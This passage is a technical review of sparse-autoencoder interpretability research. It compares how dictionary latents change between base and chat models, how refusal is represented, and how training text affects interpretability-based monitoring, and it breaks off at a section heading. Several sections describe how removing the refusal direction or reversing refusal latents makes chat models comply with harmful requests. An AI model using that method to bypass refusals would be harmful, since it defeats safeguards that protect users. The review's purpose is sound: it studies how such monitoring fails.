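Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. Galichin and colleagues found values from 0.3 to 0.7.

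The intersection ratio (IR) compares the sets of latents that fire in the two models, $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

Suppose 100 latents fire on a token in the base model and 100 fire on it in the chat model, with 50 latents common to both. The union contains 150 latents, so the ratio is 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of the base model's latents carried over. In general, if $s$ latents are shared, the ratio is $s/(200 - s)$, so the reported range of 0.1 to 0.5 corresponds to between about 18 and 67 shared latents out of 100.

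### Does low overlap mean that latents have new uses?

A low intersection ratio could mean that the dictionary represents the chat activations badly or that fine-tuning has reallocated the latents. Galichin and colleagues reject the first explanation because the transferred dictionaries lose only 7–9% in reconstruction, and they conclude that the second is correct.

But that loss is an average over all the tokens in a chat corpus, while the intersection ratio comes from a small, selected share of tokens in web text. If changing the model raised unexplained variance by 20 points on 15% of tokens and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by 3 points (assuming all tokens contribute equally to the variance). That is about the rise that was measured, so the dictionary could be reconstructing the selected tokens poorly.

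The same arithmetic weakens their case against activation similarity. The two models' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more on at least 80% of tokens, and these tokens could account for most of a good average.

The explained ratio is better evidence because it covers the selected tokens themselves. However, selecting tokens with a cosine below 0.9 makes a low ratio easy to reach. For two vectors of equal length $\ell$ and cosine $c$, the squared distance between them is $2\ell^2(1 - c)$, so the ratio's denominator is at least $0.2\,\ell^2$ on every selected token. A dictionary whose squared error is always $0.1\,\ell^2$ would therefore get a ratio of 0.5 or less on all of them, but 2.5 on an excluded token with a cosine of 0.98. The reconstruction could also be poor at a ratio of 0.7, which at a cosine of 0.5 would mean a squared error of $0.7\,\ell^2$. Reporting the dictionary's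 error on the base activations of the same tokens would have been more informative, because it would show whether fine-tuning had made these tokens harder to reconstruct.

A low reconstruction error also would not show what the latents mean. In the experiments by Dugan and colleagues, the dictionaries adapted to the fine-tuned model had much lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than the base-model dictionaries, but scored much lower on the held-out test set.

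### How much overlap to expect when nothing important changes

A third explanation for low overlap is that many latents sit close to the cut-off, where small changes turn them on or off. The intersection ratio gives a latent that barely fires the same weight as one that fires strongly. Suppose that on some token 50 latents fire with strength 10 and 50 with strength 1, while 50 more just miss the cut-off at 0.99. A slight change in the activation could replace all the weak latents with the ones just below them. The intersection ratio would then be 0.33, but the cosine between the two lists of latent strengths would be 0.99, and anyone reading the strongest latents would notice no difference.

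TopK dictionaries are especially prone to this because they fix the number of active latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a newly firing latent in such a dictionary forces another one off.

A baseline would show how much of the change is of this kind. It could be the overlap within a single model after a trivial edit to the text, or after adding a small random vector to the activations. Galichin and colleagues give no such baseline in the main text or the appendices.

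The closest substitute is Mei and Ma's *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They edited 1,000 short prompts in six ways and ran them through eight models with 27 public dictionaries. They compared the latents active before and after each edit, at the last token of a phrase that the edit left intact. Their overlap formula is the same as the intersection ratio, but they applied it to two versions of a prompt in the same model.

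| What changes | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|
| A word elsewhere in the prompt | 0.78 |
| Punctuation | 0.69 |
| An instruction to restate or answer the prompt, added around it | 0.39 |
| An unrelated sentence, added in front | 0.38 |
| A format label or envelope, added around the prompt | 0.38 |
| A competing task, added in front | 0.36 |
| The model, from base to chat (Galichin and colleagues, most divergent tokens only) | 0.1–0.5 |

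At the top of its range, fine-tuning changes the active latents less than adding an unrelated sentence to the front of the prompt does, and at the bottom it changes them much more. The comparison is loose because Mei and Ma looked at one token per prompt without selecting for divergence, and most of the dictionaries they used have thresholds instead of a fixed number of active latents. An added sentence also gives the model something new to represent, so the changes in the lower rows aren't only noise. The first two rows are closer to a noise floor, but even there 13% to 20% of the latents active after the edit weren't active before it.

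A fairer comparison would match on cosine, using pairs of activations from a single model that also have a cosine below 0.9, such as the same token with and without an extra sentence in front. If their intersection ratio also fell between 0.1 and 0.5, the ratio would show only that different activations produce different latents.

Consistency also helps distinguish flicker from reallocation. A latent near its threshold should switch on for some tokens and off for others, while a latent with a new use should keep moving in the same direction. Mei and Ma tested this for prompt edits by picking latents with large, repeated changes and checking them on new versions of the edits. These latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, versus 76% for latents drawn at random from the same candidate pool, so some of the change an edit causes is systematic. Galichin and colleagues don't report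 a comparable check for individual latents across base and chat models, although it would be the most direct test of their hypothesis.

Bolik and colleagues studied disappearing latents in 200 sequences, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun in a short sentence. They compared the latents active on the noun before and after the additions. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original latents should stay active. Typically, 20% to 60% of them switched off, and the share grew with more adjectives. Of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% ended up near zero on the noun, and few were pushed strongly negative. This is consistent with flicker, though it doesn't show how strongly those latents had fired before.

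The lost latents also scored slightly lower than the latents that stayed on in an automatic test of their labels. Bolik and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that current labels describe the lost latents less well. If the same is true after fine-tuning, some of the turnover is in latents whose labels were already doubtful.

Overlap measures used for other purposes have also needed baselines. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new kind of dictionary with an ordinary one by looking for pairs of latents that fire on the same tokens. Even between two ordinary dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, 68% of the latents in one had no match in the other. Rare latents inflate this figure, since two small sets of tokens seldom overlap much.

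If most of the turnover comes from weak latents switching on and off, users may be able to keep the old labels by ignoring weak activations. If strong latents now activate in new contexts, they need new labels. The intersection ratio can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out activation strength.

### Refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal, a behaviour the base model lacks, in Gemma 2 2B. They took harmful instructions from four safety datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, and computed the refusal direction at a middle layer, on the last token before the model's answer. They then calculated, separately for the base and chat models, how much more strongly each latent in the base dictionary fired on the harmful instructions than on the harmless ones. They kept the 64 latents with the largest differences in each model, and only 5 appeared in both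 lists.

Next, they tried to rebuild the refusal direction as the best-fitting weighted sum of the selected latents' writing directions. The chat model's 64 latents gave a vector with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction, and the base model's 64 gave 0.34. The squared cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that the latents capture, so the chat latents capture 26% and the base latents 12%. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would capture less than 3% on average. In interventions on the running chat model, the direction rebuilt from the chat latents affected refusals far more than the one rebuilt from the base latents.

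The chat list clearly contains latents that matter for refusal. But fine-tuning may not explain why only 5 latents are shared, because the prompt format changed along with the model. The researchers gave the chat model each instruction inside its chat template and took the activation at the template's last token, just before the model answers. They gave the base model the plain instruction followed by a line break and took the activation at the line break. In Mei and Ma's tests, changing the format reduced overlap to 0.38 even though the model stayed the same. Using the same format for both models, either the template or the plain one, would separate the two effects, but Galichin and colleagues report neither test.

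The count also depends on the ranking cutoff, so a latent ranked 64th in the chat model and 65th in the base model counts as not shared, even if it behaves almost identically in both. The drift hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that the chat model's refusal latents are largely inactive in the base model on the same prompts. Testing this requires the base model's activations for the other 59 latents, which the paper doesn't give.

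It also doesn't give the labels of the 59 latents, which would be the most useful detail for monitoring. If the labels are about crime, danger or apologies, they are still roughly right. If they are about cooking or tax law, the latents have taken on new meanings, and a monitor that searched the labels for "refusal" would miss them.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposes existing concepts instead of creating new ones. But the 64 latents capture only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. Some of the remainder may belong to the other 65,472 latents in the dictionary. The rest may not correspond to any latent, in which case chat training added something that the base dictionary doesn't represent.

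### Similar activations, different latents

*Feature Drift* focuses on tokens where the two models' activations have visibly diverged. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that latents can change a great deal even when the activations hardly seem to.

Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and used the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries without retraining them. At regular intervals during training, Chopra ran a fixed set of held-out examples through the model and compared the results with those from before training, using the cosine similarity of the raw activations at each token and the cosine similarity of the lists of latent strengths. The table gives the values at the end of training for the dictionaries with 262,000 latents.

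| Task | Training examples | Raw, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw similarity never falls below 0.960, while the latent similarity falls as low as 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest value as 0.509, which doesn't match its results table.) The change is largest in the late layer. After only 400 examples of the logical inference task, the latent similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740.

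Raw cosine similarity doesn't even rank the tasks correctly by how much their latents changed. At layer 22, the refusal model has a higher raw similarity than the tool-calling model (0.980 against 0.976), but its latents have changed much more (0.707 against 0.873). In the 2024 tests, low raw similarity was a good early warning that reconstruction would fail, but these figures suggest that high raw similarity doesn't guarantee that the latents still behave as before.

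Galichin and colleagues set aside every token with a raw cosine of 0.9 or more. Chopra's averages are all well above that, even though the latents changed substantially. The latents on the tokens Galichin and colleagues set aside might therefore have changed substantially too.

The starting model, which Chopra calls the base model, is actually the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, and the dictionaries also come from that version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of specialising a chat model and can't show what chat training does to a base model. The tool-calling run has only 50 training examples and 13 test examples, so it is weak evidence about agents.

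### Why the two similarities differ

A large gap between the two similarities is possible because activations can share a big component that tells the latents little. Take two vectors that share a component of length 10 and have perpendicular remainders of length 2:

$$a = (10, 2, 0), \qquad b = (10, 0, 2)$$

Their dot product is 100 and each has a squared length of 104, so their cosine is 100/104, or about 0.96. But the remainders, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their cosine is 0.

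The similarity between the latents depends on how much of the shared component the encoder's constants cancel. If they cancel 8 of the shared 10, and each of the three axes has its own latent, the latent strengths are (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). Their dot product is 4 and their squared lengths are both 8, so their cosine similarity is 0.50. If the constants cancel all 10, the latent similarity is 0, even though the raw activations are as similar as before.

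Residual streams often have a large component in common across tokens, for example when a single direction carries most of the variance. Chopra doesn't measure how large this component is in Gemma 3 1B, so this explanation of the gap is likely but not established. An easy check would be to subtract the mean activation before calculating the raw cosine. If the raw similarity then dropped to about the level of the latent similarity, the dictionary would be adding little to what the activations already showed.

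Thresholds could widen the gap further. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use JumpReLU, which sets a latent's output to zero when its input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the input falls from 2.05 to 1.95, the output drops from 2.05 to zero. One such latent makes little difference, but the effect could add up across dozens of latents near their thresholds.

Latent cosine is still more informative than the intersection ratio, because it gives more weight to strong latents. In the earlier example, replacing all 50 weak latents reduced the cosine only to 0.99. Flicker among the weakest latents is therefore unlikely to produce a value of 0.557 by itself, and some of the stronger ones have probably changed too. It is hard to say how many without a baseline. For a baseline, Chopra could have added a random vector of the same length as the real change to the starting model's activations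 and recalculated the cosine. If random changes also reduced it to about 0.56, the low value would mainly reflect how sensitive the dictionary is to any disturbance.

A smaller study suggests that the training method may affect how latents change. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, followed one latent per model family through six methods of training on human preferences. One method, ORPO, sharply reduced the latent's activation in Llama and Qwen models but not in SmolLM3. The evidence is weak because it covers so few latents, from dictionaries trained on only 200,000 tokens. The starting models were again instruction-tuned.

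### Using old labels to describe the change

Chopra also tried to identify which concepts fine-tuning had changed, using labels written before the fine-tuning. Chopra first found the main directions in which each task moved the activations, then nudged the starting model's activations along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. For the directions that caused unusually many switches, Chopra looked up the ten latents that switched most often on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their labels. A language model then sorted those labels into seven groups, including code, reasoning and safety.

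At layer 22, latents labeled as code made up 40% of the switched latents for logical inference and 25% for school mathematics, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task, and that code features may provide general structure that fine-tuning reuses.

The percentages represent only four of the 10 switched latents the method found for logical inference and five of the 20 it found for mathematics. Chopra's conclusion that safety training acts unusually early in the model also rests on small numbers. Safety training switched 30 latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, but the method keeps 10 latents for every unusual direction, so these totals mean only that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

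Another, simpler explanation for the code latents is that their labels are wrong for this text. A latent that switches on or off on a logical inference example must be active either before or after the nudge. If it was active before the nudge, it was firing on text without code in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned further, so its label was already too narrow. If it became active only after the nudge, it was responding to an artificial activation, and its label may be a poor guide to what that response means.

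Collecting fresh examples of the latent firing on the task's text, in both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, would help decide between these explanations. If the label fails in both models, it already described the latent poorly on that text before fine-tuning. Failure in the fine-tuned model is evidence that training changed what makes the latent fire only if the label fits the starting model.

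## Training dictionaries on web text and on chat text

Fresh examples can correct a wrong label, but they can't help if the dictionary has no latent for the concept. The latents a dictionary learns depend on its training text. To measure this effect, researchers have trained separate dictionaries for the same model on web text and on chats, then checked how well each one represents something the model is known to represent, usually refusal.

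### The refusal direction as a yardstick

The refusal direction is the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, usually at one layer and on the last token before the model's answer:

$$r = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{harmless}}]$$

The refusal direction $r$ is computed from the activations without a dictionary, and it affects behaviour, so we can compare a dictionary with it. If we scale $r$ to length 1, giving $\hat{r}$, and replace every activation $c$ with $c - (c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$ at every token and layer, chat models answer many harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. For most concepts, we have no such direction to compare a dictionary with. If a dictionary has no latent for sarcasm, the dictionary may have missed it, or the model may not represent sarcasm as a direction at all.

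To see how a dictionary represents the direction, one passes both sets of activations through it and subtracts the mean reconstructions. The decoder's constant cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of writing directions $v_i$:

$$r_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_i \left(\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{harmless}]\right) v_i$$

The cosine similarity between $r_{\text{SAE}}$ and $r$ measures fidelity, while sparsity depends on how many latents the sum needs to get close to $r$. A dictionary with high fidelity can still spread refusal over hundreds of latents, in which case reading a few labels won't reveal it.

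The measure covers only one concept and doesn't isolate it perfectly. $r$ also includes anything else that separates the two sets of prompts, such as words about weapons.

### Two dictionaries for one small chat model

In November 2024, the researchers who ran the July 2024 dictionary swaps trained two dictionaries for a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents, and both training runs used 400 million tokens and the same settings. They put both corpora in Qwen's chat template, treating each Pile document as a user's instruction, so the presence of the template can't explain any difference between the dictionaries.

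| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss recovered | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| Chats | The Pile | 71 | 93.66% | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 97.11% | 0.280 | 80.81% |

Each dictionary does better on its own kind of text, by about six points of explained variance. Judging by the table alone, the Pile dictionary looks usable on chats.

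The two dictionaries differed much more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction, $r$. Using 64 pairs of prompts, the researchers ranked each dictionary's latents by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless instructions. They then found the weighted sum of the top few latents' writing directions that was closest to $r$. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct $r$ better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The Pile dictionary's full reconstruction of $r$ was also worse, although it had more latents active on chats.

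The researchers then read the top three latents in each dictionary:

| Dictionary | Difference, harmful minus harmless | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.55 | Template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal |
| Chats | 0.92 | The same place, often when the request is sexual |
| Chats | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of harmless instructions |
| The Pile | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of the assistant's answer |
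| The Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and sometimes template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| The Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of harmless instructions |

The researchers took these readings from the examples that activated each latent most strongly in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS chats, in effect relabelling both dictionaries on chat text. The Pile latents still didn't look like refusal latents, so outdated labels weren't the problem. However, the researchers call their readings shallow, and six latents is a very small sample.

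The Pile latent whose writing direction was closest to $r$ often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The label "references to violence" might suit it, but a monitor that relied on it would probably also flag questions about military history. Removing this latent's direction from the model also bypassed refusals less effectively than removing the direction of the closest chat-trained latent.

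### Why the training text mattered more than the model

The researchers also trained two dictionaries on the Qwen base model, using the same tokens and formatting. The base model's dictionary trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's own dictionary trained on the Pile. Its closest single latent was also closer to that direction. For this concept, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model.

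Their explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, and a dictionary with 32,768 latents has too few to use one on something so rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a latent for the end of a harmful request reduces the squared error by 50 whenever it fires. If it fires on one token in 10,000, it reduces the average error by 0.005. A latent for semicolons in code that reduces the error by only 1, but fires on one token in 100, reduces the average by 0.01, so training favours the semicolon latent. If harmful requests end on one token in 500, as they might in a chat corpus, the first latent reduces the average by 0.1, far more than the semicolon latent does.

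A concept can also be missing from the training text. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, point out that if a feature occurs on a token with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, the chance of never seeing it in $U$ tokens is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, the chance of never seeing it in 400 million tokens is about two in three. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

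More web text probably wouldn't have helped the Pile dictionary much. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries with about 32,000 latents stopped improving noticeably in explained variance after 40 to 80 million distinct tokens, provided that training continued by repeating them. The Qwen experiment used several times that many. (A plateau in explained variance doesn't prove that no rare concept is missing, of course.)

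A base model's activations are good enough for finding refusal, possibly because a base model processing a conversation learns to predict the refusals that other assistants gave. But the dictionary's training data may not need to include answers. On the chat model, a dictionary trained only on the LMSYS instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile dictionary on most of the refusal tests.

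The ranking matches what Galichin and colleagues found for reconstruction. But if Qwen's base models saw a lot of conversation in pretraining, as they suspect of Qwen2.5, using the wrong model might hurt results more in another model family.

### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

A later result is much more favorable to web-text dictionaries. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied Gemma Scope's base dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstructed refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Training the dictionaries further on LMSYS-Chat-1M raised the similarity to 0.98. The base dictionaries capture about 74% of the direction's squared length, and the adapted ones about 96%.

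They also measured the loss at layers 12 to 16. The table gives the range of added loss across the five layers.

| Text | Model's own loss | Base dictionary | After training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, no template | 2.859 | 0.128 to 0.314 | 0.075 to 0.329 |
| Harmful prompts, with template | 5.646 | −0.281 to −0.011 | −0.021 to 0.146 |
| Model's answers | 0.299 | 0.125 to 0.179 | 0.022 to 0.036 |

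The extra training reduced the added loss on the model's answers by a factor of four to seven. Measured as loss recovered, the improvement is only from 0.98 or 0.99 to 1.00. Yeo and colleagues consider this difference inconsequential for their purposes because they choose latents from prompts, but it would matter to anyone reading latents while the model writes.

The chats may not have caused all of the improvement. The further training also gave the dictionaries more steps and, apparently, the chat model's activations. It reduced the loss on the Pile at four of the five layers, which chats alone would hardly explain. A control with the same amount of extra web text would show how much of the rise from 0.86 to 0.98 is due to the chats.

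The web-text dictionary does so much better here than the Qwen one partly because the results were measured differently. The 0.86 comes from all the active latents together, whereas the most striking Qwen result limits the number of latents. The Qwen project began when one of its researchers found that a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B spread the refusal direction over many latents. *Feature Drift* similarly reports that 64 latents from its own web-text dictionary for this model reached only 0.51. So a dictionary can contain most of the direction even when it is hard to find by reading labels.

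The choice of measure can't fully explain the different results, because the Pile dictionary also did worse than the chat dictionary on full reconstruction in Qwen. Gemma 2 2B is a larger model, and its dictionaries have roughly twice as many latents, which leaves more room for rare concepts, though both models' dictionaries have about 32 latents per activation dimension. The Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, while the Qwen ones use plain ReLU with a penalty that shrinks latent strengths. Google's training text is also proprietary and may contain more conversation than the Pile. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Still, chat training improved reconstruction in both models, so the results differ only in how badly the dictionaries trained on web text do.

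Yeo and colleagues also give labels for some latents that matter for refusal. For each model, they took the ten latents in every layer whose writing directions were closest to the refusal direction, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the output. Reversing the sign of these latents' activations made the models comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, again with dictionaries from the base model, the labels of refusal latents include "references to advertising and promotional content" and "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict". Searching the labels for "refusal" would miss both, which illustrates why Yeo and colleagues prefer to choose latents by their effects and read the labels afterwards. Since the intervention changed many latents at once, it doesn't show how much the advertising latent contributes by itself.

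### Packing unrelated documents together

Training pipelines usually join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, and they often still do this when the documents are chats. The model processes each block as one text, so its activations on one document may be influenced by an unrelated document before it. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that this does more harm in chat models than in base models. They propose Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), which runs each conversation separately, inside the model's chat template.

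They compared it with packed web text and packed chats on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, using 40.96 million training tokens each time. GPT-4o looked at the five contexts where each latent fired most strongly and scored the pattern from 1 to 5, where 4 means a clear pattern with one or two exceptions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training text | Packing | Latents scoring 4 or 5 |
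|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Blocks of 2,048 tokens | 7.0% |
| Chats | Blocks of 2,048 tokens | 10.2% |
| Chats (FAST) | One conversation at a time | 21.1% |

Changing the text added about 3 points, and running conversations separately added about 11. Li and colleagues describe the template as part of FAST, so if the packed chats didn't use it, the template may account for some of the 11 points. Context length doesn't seem to be the cause. FAST allows up to 8,192 tokens, but reconstruction on Llama-3.1-8B was almost as good with a limit of 2,048, and 96.6% of the conversations fit within that limit.

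Nearly four in five FAST latents score 3 or less, which may have to do with the small training budget. The Qwen refusal experiment used about ten times as many tokens, and the smallest budget Koriagin and colleagues tested was 128 million tokens. With so little training, FAST might do better because it learns faster, and packed training might catch up later. FAST's gradients were less noisy during the first 100 steps, which fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues put 512 unrelated tokens in front of each conversation, the gradients became noisier again, so unrelated context affects training. However, that test measured the gradients, not the quality of the latents.

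The scores also depend only on each latent's five strongest contexts, so a latent can score 5 even if its weaker activations follow no pattern. All the evaluation text came from conversations. An agent's context can contain instructions, code, several files and the output of unrelated searches, so it may resemble a packed block more than a short chat.

### FAST on special tokens

FAST improves reconstruction most on the chat template's special tokens. The paper's headline comparison covers only these tokens, at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where the error is 0.6468 with FAST and 5.1985 with training on packed web text. These errors are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so the squared error is $2^{5.1985-0.6468}$, or about 23, times larger with packed web text. Over all tokens, it is only about 1.5 times larger.

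Training on packed chats gives a squared error of 1.5093 on the same special tokens, less than twice FAST's. Most of this gain therefore comes from training on chats at all, as expected, since Pile documents normally contain no template tokens. Packing seems to affect how clear the latents are more than how well the template is reconstructed.

In a few early layers, however, dictionaries trained on packed chats reconstructed the special tokens slightly better than those trained with FAST. The JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B are a stranger exception. FAST's squared error on special tokens was about 36 times smaller than that of packed chats, but substituting its reconstruction changed the model's predictions at those tokens about 50 times more (a KL divergence of 0.0015 against 0.00003), though both changes are small. Li and colleagues don't give L0 alongside these errors,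 so some dictionaries may reconstruct better because they use more latents.

### Adding a domain without retraining

Full retraining has a cost beyond compute, because every latent can move and every old label then needs checking. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the original dictionary alone and training a small second one on what it misses. The method, SAE Boost, works as follows:

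1. Run text from the new domain through the model and the original dictionary, and calculate the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on each token.
2. Train the second dictionary to predict $e$ from the activation $x$. In the experiments it has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token.
3. When using the dictionaries, add the two outputs, $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$.

They tested it on chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. For Qwen2.5-7B, explained variance rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian and from 0.693 to 0.774 on the debates. On general web text, it stayed within 0.002 of its original 0.719. Fine-tuning the whole dictionary on the debates raised explained variance there to 0.850 but lowered it to 0.515 on general text.

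That last figure is relevant to the dictionaries that Yeo and colleagues trained further on chats, and to Mistral's base dictionary, which was repaired with 5 million tokens. A fully fine-tuned dictionary may describe the text it was first trained on much less well than before. With SAE Boost, the original latents fire exactly as before, so only the 1,024 new ones need labels.

Koriagin and colleagues didn't test SAE Boost on chats, and refusal might be a hard case for it. The second dictionary learns only from the original dictionary's errors, and little error remains if the original already reconstructs most of the refusal direction from dozens of badly labeled latents. For Gemma 2 2B, a cosine of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the direction's squared length as error. SAE Boost could form a latent for that quarter, but the rest would stay spread over the old latents, with their old labels.

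### How much dictionaries differ by chance

The Qwen researchers trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text. One isn't enough, because training doesn't always find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other, once by reading directions and once by writing directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only about 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B.

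Some of the unshared latents track real concepts. Shared latents had better labels on average, but one latent without a counterpart fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. A dictionary trained with one seed can therefore lack a real concept that another seed finds. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of nine dictionaries. The latents that fired least often were the ones without counterparts in any other dictionary. A latent for refusal on web text could easily be in this group, and if so, whether a Pile dictionary has one would depend partly on the seed.

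Standard scores don't show this kind of variation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. With randomly chosen training data, loss recovered ranged only from 0.984 to 0.989, and the automatic label score from 0.852 to 0.867. According to the paper's subtitle, such functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

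The Qwen result is probably more reliable than you would expect with only one dictionary trained per combination. Its dictionaries use plain ReLU, and Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries agree across seeds more than TopK ones do. The advantage of chats was also large, and it appeared in the chat model's dictionary, the base model's and the one trained on instructions alone. But the ratio of 32 latents to one could easily change with another seed. Training five dictionaries per corpus on such a small model would take little compute and would show how much the ratio varies.

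### What recent releases train on

By 2025, it was reasonably clear that a dictionary for chats should learn from chats. The public releases have followed this only in part.

Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, goes furthest in adapting dictionaries to chat. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind promises a chat version of every base dictionary. The extra training for these versions used the chat model's own answers, so both the model and the text differ from those used for the base dictionaries.

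*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, and only the dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B come from a chat version. In June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presented dictionaries for Qwen3 chat models, on the grounds that chat models are closer to what people deploy. But their training text is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. If the refusal experiment is a guide, switching to a chat model matters less than switching to chat text.

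*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also uses web text to train dictionaries for a chat model. It trains transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2. The text was joined and cut into equal pieces, which is the packing that Li and colleagues warn against.

| Release | Models | Training text |
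|---|---|---|
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | Chat | Packed web text |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Base and chat | Proprietary text, then the chat model's own answers for the chat versions |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Six base, one chat | Proprietary pretraining data |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Chat | FineWeb-Edu |

According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma Scope 2 leaves start, end and padding tokens out of training. Qwen-Scope drops activations with norms above an unspecified cutoff, so its users can't tell whether the filter removed any of the template tokens on which the Qwen refusal latents fired. None of these releases lists tool-use transcripts among its training data, so someone using them to monitor an agent is relying on latents learned mainly from web pages or ordinary chats.

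## How chat templates and speaker roles change activations

A chat template adds a few tokens around a message, including a marker that opens the turn. Because each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, this marker can shift the activations on every word after it. A latent may therefore start or stop firing on a sentence whose wording hasn't changed.

### How a turn marker can switch a latent on

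Suppose a latent labeled "instructions for deleting files" fires when its input is above 2.0 (all numbers here are illustrative). On a web page, the content of a sentence contributes 1.6, so the latent does not fire. In a chat, the same content still contributes 1.6, but the turn marker adds 0.7, which raises the input to 2.3, and the latent fires. A marker can also prevent a latent from firing. If the content contributes 2.3 and the marker subtracts 0.7, the latent fires on the web page but not in the chat.

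The two contributions add up because the encoder takes a dot product. If $c$ is the part of the activation that comes from the content and $u$ is the shift caused by the marker, a latent with reading direction $w$ receives

$$w \cdot (c + u) = w \cdot c + w \cdot u$$

A latent whose reading direction is perpendicular to $u$ isn't affected. For the others, the marker in effect moves the threshold. With a shift of +0.7, the content in a chat only has to contribute 1.3, so the latent might fire on a vague remark about old files, and its label becomes too narrow. With a shift of −0.7, the content must contribute 2.7, and a monitor would miss all but the most explicit instructions. A shift of +2.1 would make the latent fire on every token of the turn unless the content offset the shift.

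If the shift is constant, raising the threshold to 2.7 in chats corrects it, and the latent fires on the same sentences as before, with the same label. This doesn't work if the shift varies by sentence. TopK dictionaries have no fixed threshold, so the effect there depends on whether the marker raises this latent more than its competitors.

### The same text in different roles

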